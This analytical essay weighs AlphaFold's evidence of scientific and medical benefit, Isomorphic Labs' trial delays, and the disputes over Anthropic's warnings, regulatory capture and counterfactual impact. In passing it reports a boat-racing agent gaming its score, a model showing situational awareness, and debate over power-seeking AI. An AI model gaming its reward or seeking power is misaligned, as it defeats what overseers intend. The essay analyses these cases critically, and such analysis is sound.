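In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, opened a free database of 365,000 predicted protein structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the database had more than 200 million. In *AlphaFold two years on*, DeepMind researchers Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) counted 1.34 million visitors from more than 190 countries. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and David Baker of the University of Washington received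 the other half for designing new proteins by computer.

Estimates of how many scientists use AlphaFold depend on what counts as use. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 200,000 papers have incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) estimate a similar total of 218,000 papers in *AI in Science*, but only about 41,000 of these cite AlphaFold directly. The rest, at least four-fifths, cite it only through other papers, and they warn that their method probably overstates day-to-day use. Hill and Stein found that about 2 percent of all protein papers cited AlphaFold by 2024, a remarkably high share for a single invention.

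### What AlphaFold changed in biology

The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but she did not know how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. The prediction led her team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. The team ran further experiments to confirm the idea and published it in 2024.

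Hill and Stein, who tell this story, wanted to know whether the same thing was happening across biology. They tracked 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8 percent of known proteins in their source already had an experimental structure when the database opened, so AlphaFold added little information about them. The others got a structure for the first time. The economists counted papers about each protein, leaving out papers that reported structures, and compared the growth of the two groups:

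relative effect = (papers on unsolved proteins, after ÷ before) / (papers on solved proteins, after ÷ before) − 1

The effect was 16 to 25 percent, depending on how papers about several proteins were counted, and reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and by 2024 papers on previously unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones. Both suggest that AlphaFold caused the shift.

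This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, but weaker evidence that biology as a whole sped up. A relative effect of 20 percent could mean research on unsolved proteins grew by a fifth, or research on solved proteins shrank by a sixth. Solved proteins also started with at least nine times as many papers each, so a large percentage gain for unsolved proteins can amount to few papers.

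AlphaFold has not replaced experiments either. Hill and Stein found that researchers kept adding experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, at about the same rate as before. One reason may be that the predictions contain errors. Terwilliger and colleagues estimated that about 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are significantly out of position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug developer may need the shape it takes when a drug binds to it.

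Experimenters use AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret their own X-ray data. By early 2024, AlphaFold had supplied more than half of the reported starting models for proteins with no similar solved structure, compared with 10 percent for other proteins.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found a much larger effect on experiments. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than the baseline group in structural biology. This is compatible with a flat total number of structures, because the most productive researchers may have been the quickest to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce this problem, but accept that they cannot prove causation. The gain in publications was only 2.5 percent per researcher. Google DeepMind presents the study as independent. The Innovation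 Growth Lab, which carried it out, acknowledges Google DeepMind's support but states that it kept full control of the methods and the report.

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold leads experimenters to study unfamiliar proteins. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) examined 245,396 experimental structures. The share of new structures that were unlike earlier ones had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend.

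Mohnen and Gans compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Among proteins that AlphaFold covers fully, follow-up structures of those already solved rose by 64 percent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and those that appeared tended to be close to proteins biologists already knew. If this continues, future AI systems will learn from an archive with more detail but little more variety.

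Sun and colleagues compared the field with its own past, so other changes around 2021 could have contributed to the shift they found. The shift was concentrated in papers citing AlphaFold, but researchers who had already chosen an unfamiliar protein would have more reason to use AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins with one another in the same years. This rules out changes that affected the whole field equally, but it would also miss the effect if AlphaFold encouraged exploration in general. The effect on experimenters is therefore uncertain. The evidence is more consistent for biologists who use structures in other research. Hill and Stein, like Sun and colleagues, found that these biologists had moved towards less-studied proteins.

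Free access seems to have helped researchers with fewer resources. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities, judging by their share of publications in top journals. AlphaFold also became easier to use without specialist help. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) reports that AlphaFold's effect on collaboration between structural biologists and computer scientists weakened from 2022 to 2024, and attributes this to simpler tools.

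### The path to patients

AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can produce a large scientific benefit, but it doesn't show that patients have benefited. Hill and Stein measured early drug research by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein. They found no significant increase for proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted. Their estimate is imprecise, though, and companies keep much of this testing private.

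Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as baseline papers to be cited in a clinical article. They found no such increase for the researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold. A citation also shows only that a clinical researcher referred to the paper, not that the work led to an effective treatment.

Drug developers need to know a protein's role in disease as well as its structure, and biologists had barely studied many of the newly predicted proteins. Even when a protein is well understood, developing a drug takes years. Researchers published the structure of HIV-1 protease, an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself, in 1989, and the FDA approved the first drug to block it in 1995. Six years was exceptionally fast and reflected the urgency of the AIDS epidemic. At the more typical 10 to 15 years, the first drugs based on the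 2021 database would arrive between 2031 and 2036. The absence of such drugs in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against AlphaFold, but its benefits for patients are still a forecast.

Isomorphic Labs is DeepMind's main attempt to make that forecast come true. Hassabis founded it within Alphabet in 2021. In Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026), he described its purpose as a "mission to solve all diseases". He repeated the aim when he announced the next funding round, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?*. He told NDTV that he wants a platform that can produce hundreds of drugs a year.

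Drug companies have made smaller commitments than investors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, and that both will pay more if the research reaches agreed milestones. Lilly's milestone payments could reach $1.7 billion, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Johnson & Johnson became a partner in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Investors have put in $7.7 billion over three rounds, more than 90 times the two known upfront payments combined.

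Isomorphic Labs has pushed back its first clinical trial as its funding has grown. CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports the first delay, which Hassabis announced at Davos in January 2026.

| Date | Funding raised | When Hassabis or the company expected the first trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $600 million (March) | By the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | – | By the end of 2026 |
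| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | By the end of 2026 |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | No updated date; more to announce in 2027 |

Isomorphic missed its first target date for a trial. By mid-November 2026 it had not announced one, and Hassabis no longer gave a date, although he said its regulatory submissions were on track. In its funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) claimed positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease but published no data. Accounts of its progress differ. The Pharma Letter wrote earlier in 2026 that several candidates were already in the final studies before human testing, while NDTV wrote in November that the first cancer program was only "near preclinical studies". A delay of about a year is minor in drug development, but it is awkward for a company that mainly promises to develop drugs faster.

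Isomorphic Labs' best public evidence comes from computer tests. In February 2026, the company reported that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test. AlphaFold 3 is a 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2 that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. On the cases least like its training data, the new engine placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The Pharma Letter points out that nobody outside the company has replicated these results. Better predictions of this kind could reduce the number of compounds chemists have to make and test.

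NDTV also reported that no regulator had ever approved an AI-designed drug. Whether that is true depends on what counts as "AI-designed", since China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, the AI-assisted COVID-19 pill. Neither Mprosevir nor AI drug design in general is evidence of whether AlphaFold's predictions have helped patients.

### Whether such benefits need general AI

AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures but cannot write a research plan or run a laboratory. The labs' warnings of catastrophe mostly concern much more general systems. AlphaFold therefore supports the premise that advanced AI could bring very large benefits, but it doesn't show that those benefits require frontier AI. Some critics of the labs propose building only specialised systems.

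AlphaFold also depended on decades of public science. Since the 1990s, journals have required researchers to deposit protein structures in the Protein Data Bank. At $100,000 each, the roughly 130,000 distinct structures now available would have cost $13 billion. CASP supplied an agreed test of success. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress when it is applied to a clearly defined bottleneck with existing data.

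Few problems in medicine meet those conditions. There is no archive of 130,000 treatments for ageing and their effects on people. Someone would first have to decide what to measure, run the experiments and interpret the results, which is the work Amodei imagines his virtual biologist doing. Problems like this may require a general system, but AlphaFold's success isn't evidence either way, because AlphaFold didn't have to do that work.

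DeepMind treats AlphaFold as a product of its general research. Google DeepMind's account of its history starts with a program that learned to play 49 Atari games, then moves to AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion, to "increasingly general" successors, and then to AlphaFold. The systems do share techniques. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a method of weighing how parts of the input relate to each other, which is also central to language models. But a specialised system can use a technique from general AI research without needing a general model.

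DeepMind can give a better reply by pointing to newer systems that run on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. AI co-scientist, which Google introduced in February 2025, uses several Gemini-based agents to propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. In one test, it took two days to suggest how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but had not yet published it. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, uses Gemini to write and revise computer programs while an automatic test scores each version. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires.

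Both results show that general models can contribute to science, and AI co-scientist comes closer than AlphaFold to the mission's idea of one capability that serves many fields. But neither shows that these benefits required general models. The Imperial researchers had already found their answer without the system. AlphaEvolve needs problems where a computer can check each attempt, and specialised systems also do well on many of those.

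Isomorphic Labs now combines the two approaches. It describes an engine that uses simulation models alongside AI agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". The company gives no figures for how much the agents add. Comparing the engine's results with and without them would test DeepMind's case for general AI far more directly than AlphaFold can.

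## Answering the charges of doomerism and regulatory capture

The labs also cite AI's benefits when they reply to critics. Amodei wrote his 2024 essay partly because people thought he was a doomer, and he has brought up medicine and disease again in later disputes about his motives.

Critics often charge both that safety-focused labs exaggerate the danger of AI and that they do so to obtain regulation that hurts their rivals, but the two charges need different evidence. A company could sincerely overestimate the danger and ask for rules that cost it money, or it could be right about the danger and still lobby for rules that suit it. Even proof that Anthropic believes its own warnings would not show whether the warnings are accurate or the rules fair.

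### Jensen Huang and the "outrageous lie"

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Asked about this at a trade show in Paris that June, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Nolan, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, 2025). According to Huang, Amodei believes that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang expected AI to make some jobs obsolete and create many others. He argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive. He added that developers who want AI to be safe should work in the open, not "in a dark room".

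Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI. It pointed out that he had proposed a national transparency standard that would also apply to his own company.

Amodei himself replied on 30 July, in a podcast interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Singju Post (2025) transcribed. Kantrowitz summarised Huang's criticism as the claim that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called this the most outrageous lie he had ever heard. Kantrowitz had added the part about control to what Huang said in Paris, but Amodei also denied ever suggesting that only Anthropic should build the technology.

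Anthropic's public documents support him on this. Its "calculated bet" is that safety-focused labs, in the plural, should be at the frontier. The bet implies that some developers deserve less trust than others, and Amodei told Kantrowitz in Big Technology's profile *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he had left earlier employers because their stated ideals were not sincere. Rivals understandably resent this. In the same profile, an OpenAI spokesperson complained about people who say AI is too risky for anyone but themselves to develop. Some of Amodei's former colleagues at OpenAI had already seen his focus on safety as a way to take control of that company.

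The word "doomer" angered Amodei for a personal reason. His father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness. Within about four years, a medical breakthrough raised the cure rate for the disease from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent. Amodei was studying physics at Princeton when his father died, and the loss helped persuade him to switch to biology, which he later left for AI. He told Kantrowitz that he understood the urgency of AI's benefits better than almost anyone, and that people who cheer for acceleration online don't seem to care what the technology could do for others.

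Kantrowitz then asked whether this urgency might lead Amodei to speed up a technology that nobody can control. Amodei described how often he had warned about AI despite attacks from people who run much larger companies. Kantrowitz pointed out that Amodei was still assuming control was possible. Amodei replied that he saw no evidence that it was impossible, and that developers had become better at controlling their models with each release. He said he would call for a big slowdown if models became much more powerful while safety methods stayed the same, and that he was warning people early so that a slowdown would not be necessary.

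In 2025, Amodei presented his warnings as an alternative to slowing down, and he was angry when people said he wanted to slow down. Just over a year later, he was calling for pacing. That is consistent with the condition he had set, but it makes part of his complaint about the "doomer" label out of date.

Nvidia had its own interest in the dispute, because Amodei wanted the US government to restrict chip sales to China. The company told Kantrowitz that "regulatory capture against open source", meaning models that anyone can download and modify, would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that Amodei dismissed the issue as a red herring, because people cannot read a language model as they can read ordinary software. This only partly answers Huang, because Anthropic itself argues that safety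 researchers need access to the inside of powerful models, and downloadable models give that access to people outside the labs.

Huang has not changed his mind. In July 2026 he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), and urged the US government not to let "science fiction" influence policy. He feared that overreaction would slow AI adoption and weaken America's competitive position.

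### Jack Clark's essay and David Sacks's accusation

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set off the next dispute with a talk at a conference in Berkeley, which he published on 13 October 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes turn out to be a pile of clothes or a lampshade. But when people turn the light on AI, Clark argues, they find "a real and mysterious creature".

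Clark's optimism is narrower than Amodei's, and he does not describe cures or an end to poverty. He defines a technology optimist as someone who thinks developers can build AGI and that it might arrive soon. He is also optimistic about making AI work for people, though he does not think success is certain.

Clark is afraid partly because developers struggle to specify what they want. In 2016, he and Amodei wrote about a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program was supposed to finish the race, but it was rewarded for its score, so it drove in circles indefinitely to keep hitting the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark believes that training a language model to be "helpful" involves the same problem. He also worried that AI systems were starting to write parts of the code for their successors. Anthropic's latest model, Claude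 Sonnet 4.5, had also shown more signs of situational awareness, sometimes behaving as if it knew what it was, and this concerned Clark whether or not the model was conscious.

The boat is good evidence that an AI system can pursue the wrong goal, but neither it nor Clark's fairy-tale imagery shows how much damage a more capable system would do in the same position. He wrote that he was sure the pile of clothes was coming to life, and a critic would find more exaggeration in sentences like that than in his claims about current models.

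His proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he invited the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, children's safety and misbehaving models. But he also predicted a crisis, and observed that crises let politicians justify more ambitious policies.

David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar", responded the next day by accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Nextgov reported in *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Clark's essay is weak evidence of capture, because the only duties it proposed were disclosure requirements for companies like his own. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

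Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which does not mention Sacks. He opens with AI as "a force for human progress" and agrees with Vice President JD Vance that society should maximise helpful applications such as medical breakthroughs. He lists Anthropic's work with the government, including a $200 million defence agreement and a pledge to speed up the use of AI in health care. He acknowledges one disagreement, over a bill's ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed and the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

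Amodei also denied that Anthropic wanted to harm startups, noting that tens of thousands of them are its customers. This answers only part of the accusation, because Anthropic could want many startups to build products on Claude and still want few to train competing models.

The statement also denies that Claude is unusually politically biased. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated the whole text as an attempt to placate the administration. In December 2025, Jones reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei had met officials and senators from both parties. He agreed with Trump that America and its allies should win the AI race.

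### What the benefits add to these replies

Huang and Sacks suggested that Anthropic's warnings come from fear, self-interest or both. Amodei uses AI's benefits to offer another motive. He told Kantrowitz that he feels obliged to warn people because the world could be so good if everything goes right. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has more to lose from a catastrophe than someone who expects little from it.

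This reasoning is sound, and the story of his father makes it hard to believe that Amodei simply dislikes technology. But large benefits also make each year of delay more harmful, so they don't by themselves favour caution. They also don't show how likely a catastrophe is, and Amodei's reasons for wanting cures have no bearing on whether people will be able to control powerful AI.

Citing AI's benefits does even less to answer the charge of regulatory capture. A company can sincerely believe that AI will cure most diseases and still prefer rules that leave it with fewer competitors. If AI is as valuable as Amodei expects, a protected market position would be worth even more.

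Agreeing with Vance about medicine was also easy because almost everyone wants medical breakthroughs. The agreement did nothing to resolve the dispute over state laws.

### From "avoid doomerism" to rejecting "better marketing"

In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, Amodei turned the charge of doomerism on others. He asked people who discuss AI's risks to "avoid doomerism", including the quasi-religious kind. He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and calling for extreme measures without enough evidence. He believed this caused a backlash that left policymakers more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers, just as the dangers were getting closer.

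He thinks prophecies of doom are unhelpful for the same reasons as the prophecies of salvation he criticised in 2024. He also admitted that AI might progress more slowly than he expected and that some of the risks might never materialise. In the 2025 interview, he put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 to 25 percent. He also wrote that the odds of overcoming the risks are good, so his warnings don't fit the strict meaning of doomerism.

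Amodei's advice also applies to his colleague Clark. Three months earlier, Clark had compared AI to a creature from a fairy tale, which is the kind of language Amodei says puts people off.

In June 2026 Amodei criticised people in the AI industry who had begun to treat public hostility as a public relations problem and to say that AI needs "better marketing". He rejected this view completely, writing that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, not because AI executives have been too gloomy. He saw public concern as democratic accountability functioning as it should, and said the challenge was to turn it into workable policies before it became "formless anger and violence".

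The two essays are compatible. In January he told people who were worried about AI to be careful with their claims, and in June he told the industry not to talk the public out of its worries. But he held the two groups to different standards, judging the most alarmed speakers partly by how the public reacted to them, which is a question of marketing. The June essay also limits what a benefit vision can do, since describing possible cures will not make people safer if they are worried because the dangers are real.

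His view of regulation changed more than his view of rhetoric. In January he favoured limited rules while researchers looked for stronger evidence of danger, and said that such evidence should lead to stronger rules. By June he thought that evidence existed, above all in the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and he called for binding regulation. Because his main example came from his own company's model, critics who suspect Anthropic of exaggerating have reason to want outside confirmation.

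### Testing the capture charge

The best test for regulatory capture is to look at which rules Anthropic has supported and whom they would affect. The table summarises three kinds of rules, based on Amodei's descriptions.

| Rules | What they would do | Who is exempt | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency laws: SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York | Make large developers disclose how they handle safety | Companies with annual revenue under $500 million | It must comply, but already publishes much of this information |
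| US export controls on advanced chips | Deny China the hardware it needs to build powerful AI | Developers in the US and allied countries | Its Chinese competitors become weaker |
| The testing plan of June 2026 | Require outside tests and let the government block dangerous models | Models trained with less than a set amount of computation | The government could block its next model |

Anthropic also backed a transparency law in Illinois, SB 315, and has called for a federal standard.

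When regulation favours large companies, it often does so through fixed costs. If complying with a transparency law cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 0.07 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. Companies below the threshold would pay nothing, though, and the cost would be an even smaller share of revenue for giants such as Google. The only companies at a disadvantage to Anthropic would be those with more than $500 million in revenue but less than Anthropic has.

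Amodei says that Anthropic supported the exemption in SB 53 and proposed an early version of it. This is the best evidence against the capture charge. Anthropic's annual revenue was only about $100 million in 2023, when it was already building frontier models, so the law would have exempted it then. A company trying to keep out new competitors would be unlikely to support exempting companies as small as it had recently been.

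The transparency laws also place little burden on Anthropic. Amodei describes them as an attempt to make every frontier company adopt practices Anthropic already follows. Its reports on new models often run to hundreds of pages, and he says the company could have spent that effort on gaining a commercial advantage. A law that forces rivals to do the same work removes a disadvantage Anthropic chose for itself, so the company would want it whether its motives were sincere or selfish.

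Export controls fit the charge of regulatory capture better. They are central to Amodei's argument about authoritarian governments, but they also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors, while Nvidia loses sales. Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control and says it gave up significant revenue by doing so. That makes its security concern more believable, though the controls would help Anthropic's business even if the concern were mistaken.

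The June plan could hurt Anthropic the most. Outside organisations would test large models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse a model's release. The most advanced models seem most likely to fail, and Anthropic makes some of them. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

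But the June plan is also more open to capture than the transparency laws. Amodei's outline bases the threshold on computation, so a young company with little revenue would need outside testing if it trained a large enough model. Open-source developers would face a special problem, because they cannot recall or switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Nvidia's complaint about open source is more convincing against this plan than against SB 53. Anthropic has promised substantial money to promote its proposals, and a company that helps write the tests will have an advantage in passing them.

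Anthropic's record on stricter legislation is ambiguous evidence about its motives. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, because he feared that rules written too early would impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. If Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals as much as possible, it should have welcomed the bill. But a company that simply wanted to avoid costs would also have had doubts.

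There is stronger evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. While at Google, Amodei co-wrote a paper on how AI could misbehave, and he and Clark wrote about the boat in 2016, years before they co-founded Anthropic. Their fears cannot have started as an Anthropic lobbying strategy, although the money they have since made could still influence which rules they prefer.

Amodei's willingness to annoy the government is weaker evidence than it seems. He wrote in January 2026 that people had advised Anthropic to stop speaking out, and that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it continued to do so. This suggests that honesty about risks did not hurt the business, so speaking out was not much of a sacrifice. A reputation for candour may even attract customers and investors.

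Better evidence would come from cases where safety and profit clearly conflict. It would count in Anthropic's favour if the company supported a rule that delayed its own model but not a rival's, or accepted a regulator's decision to block a release. Records of the amendments it requested in private would also help. Evidence that it had asked for tests only its own models could easily pass would support the critics.

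### The objection from people who are more worried

Other critics think Amodei is not worried enough. In his January 2026 response to "The Adolescence of Technology", Mowshowitz welcomed much of the essay but thought its weakest part was its discussion of people more worried than Amodei. He objected that Amodei used "doomerism" as a slur and called people quasi-religious instead of answering their arguments. He found this odd from the head of a company called Anthropic, in an essay that opens with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*.

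Mowshowitz also disputes Amodei's explanation of the backlash. He blames a coordinated campaign by people with money and power at stake, and says many people decided the danger was overblown as time passed without a disaster. But he thinks his own side made mistakes too, including the open letter calling for a pause and some proposed laws that would have covered models that were too small.

Part of the disagreement is about what the more worried people believe. Amodei wrote that their case assumes an AI focused single-mindedly on one narrow goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone, replied that the number of goals makes no difference. Suppose an AI assigns a value to the world according to this formula:

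value = 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant clocks

Such an AI has three goals, and more power and resources would help it with all of them. Adding a hundred more goals would not remove its incentive to seek them. Theorists use an AI with a single goal as their example only because it is easier to explain.

Yudkowsky is right that Amodei misdescribed the argument on this point. But Amodei also objected that training can shape how an AI pursues its goals as well as the goals themselves. An AI that has learned to be honest may not seek power even when power would be useful. Mowshowitz answers that power would also appeal to an AI guided by virtues or moral rules, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would outgrow the psychological quirks of today's models. Both his answer and Amodei's confidence in training are predictions about systems that don't exist yet.

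Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei narrows the range of policies people will consider. He says Anthropic has used its preference for "surgical" regulation against proposals that were already quite limited, including SB 1047. He quotes Harlan Stewart, who says Amodei reverses the burden of proof. Stewart argues that a company whose project might destroy the world should have to show that the project is safe, instead of demanding definitive proof that it is dangerous.

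Amodei had already rejected the strongest form of the pessimists' position in his 2025 interview, where he called it "gobbledygook" to claim a logical proof that nobody can make AI safe. That reply works against people who claim such a proof, but not against those who think catastrophe is likely, or just too likely to risk.

Amodei does not respond to Mowshowitz in the June essay, but he does consider a wider range of measures. He now wants governments to be able to block models, and he accepts that harsher measures may become necessary if AI starts to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He still prefers to wait for that danger to appear before acting, whereas the people he calls doomers think that waiting could leave no time to act.

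## From AI's benefits to one lab's decision to build

Even if every forecast in "Machines of Loving Grace" is correct, Anthropic's decision to build AI can be credited only with the benefits that depend on that decision. If other developers would create powerful AI anyway, most of the cures the essay predicts would arrive without Anthropic, perhaps a little later. If they would not, both the cures and the danger depend on Anthropic, and the company cannot say that the danger was coming regardless.

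In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei argued that abstaining from building powerful AI would achieve little: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." But those rivals would also deliver AI's benefits nearly as fast, so by his own reasoning Anthropic can take little credit for them.

If Anthropic didn't build frontier AI, the effect could fall anywhere between no delay and no AI at all. Rivals might need an extra month or an extra decade to build it. The longer the delay would be, the more Anthropic speeds up the benefits by building, and the more responsible it is for the danger arriving when it does.

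### One lab's net effect

A lab's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes compared with a world without it:

net effect = benefits the lab brings forward or improves − harm from any risk it adds + harm avoided through any risk it removes

A lab brings benefits forward if its work makes a treatment arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. People can die because a treatment comes a few years too late, as Amodei's father did. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that he says would not have been treatable even fifty years ago. A lab can also improve the benefits, for example by working on diseases of poor countries that its rivals would have neglected.

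A lab can both add and remove risk. Its models may misbehave, and competition from it may push other developers to move faster. But its researchers may also invent safety methods that other companies adopt, or give defenders better tools against attacks. Sales are not a benefit in themselves, because most customers who could not buy Claude would buy something similar.

### An illustrative example

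About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, which is far more generous than the pace of clinical trials allows. It would save 30 million lives a year, so a lab that brought powerful AI forward by one month would save about 2.5 million.

Now suppose the lab also changes the chance that AI kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected effect is:

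net lives saved = 2.5 million × months earlier − 8.2 billion × change in the chance that everyone dies

For a gain of one month, the two terms cancel when the chance rises by 2.5 million / 8.2 billion, which is about 0.03 percentage points, or one in 3,300. The answer changes completely if the lab lowers the risk instead:

| Effect on when powerful AI arrives | Effect on the chance that everyone dies | Expected result |
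|---|---|---|
| One month earlier | None | 2.5 million lives saved |
| One month earlier | Up 0.03 points | About zero |
| One month earlier | Up 0.1 points | 5.7 million lives lost |
| One month earlier | Down 0.1 points | 10.7 million lives saved |
| None | Down 0.1 points | 8.2 million lives saved |
| Three months later | Down 0.1 points | 0.7 million lives saved |

A lab that lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth having even if it delayed every cure by three months, while one that raised it by as much would have to bring AI forward by more than three months to make up for it.

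Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within 0.03 percentage points, and informed guesses differ by tens of points. A lab therefore cannot justify itself by pointing to the cures it speeds up unless it also has good reason to believe that it doesn't raise the risk. Critics cannot measure a rise of 0.03 points either, so both sides have to argue about whether the lab makes catastrophe more or less likely overall.

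The threshold depends on what one counts. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be a tenth as bad on this measure, so its probability could rise ten times as much before cancelling the gain. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold, because people who die in a typical year are older than average and have fewer years left to gain. Counting future generations lowers it much further, since extinction would prevent them from existing.

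The threshold also rises with each month the lab saves. In November 2026 Amodei said that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the leader vanished and the runner-up reached the same point three months later, the leader's contribution in this example would be 7.5 million lives, and a 0.09-point rise in risk would cancel it. The true gain could be smaller, because the runner-up would hire some of the leader's staff and win its customers. It could also be larger, if the runner-up moves so fast only because it has a leader to chase.

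### Replaceability, for people and for companies

Philosophers and career advisers have studied the same problem for individual workers. They call it replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do a job if you turned it down.

Bernard Williams gave the classic case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would have to tell George to take the job. He objected that utilitarianism treats George's deepest commitments as just one more item in the calculation.

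Anthropic's "calculated bet" has almost the same structure, because the company builds frontier AI to avoid leaving that work to less careful developers. Someone who shares Williams's doubts could object to that choice even if Anthropic's calculation is correct.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill used replaceability to defend taking a lucrative job, even a morally controversial one, and giving away much of the pay. He argued that this can often do more good than working for a charity. If someone declines the job, the company will hire somebody else and do much the same harm, but their replacement probably won't donate the money.

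MacAskill's argument depends on the donor's gift, which would not have happened without her. The same test applies to a lab. If rivals would soon have offered similar models, then most of the good and harm that Claude does would have happened anyway, and Anthropic cannot dismiss the harm on those grounds while taking credit for the cures. Its own contribution is whatever it does differently, which according to Amodei is mainly its work on safety.

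Replacement is also rarely complete. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that MacAskill co-founded, did much to popularise replaceability and later cautioned that it had overstated the idea's importance. An employer who loses a good candidate may settle for a weaker one or leave the post empty, and whoever takes the post leaves another job undone. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its money and staff would have gone to OpenAI or Google, and some to other work.

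In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Researchers with an offer from a rival would have worked on frontier AI anyway, so hiring them adds little to the speed of the field. But a reputation for responsibility may also attract people who would otherwise have refused to build frontier models, and hiring them speeds the field up. Knowing how many of each Anthropic has hired would help a good deal in estimating its net effect, but Amodei gives no figures.

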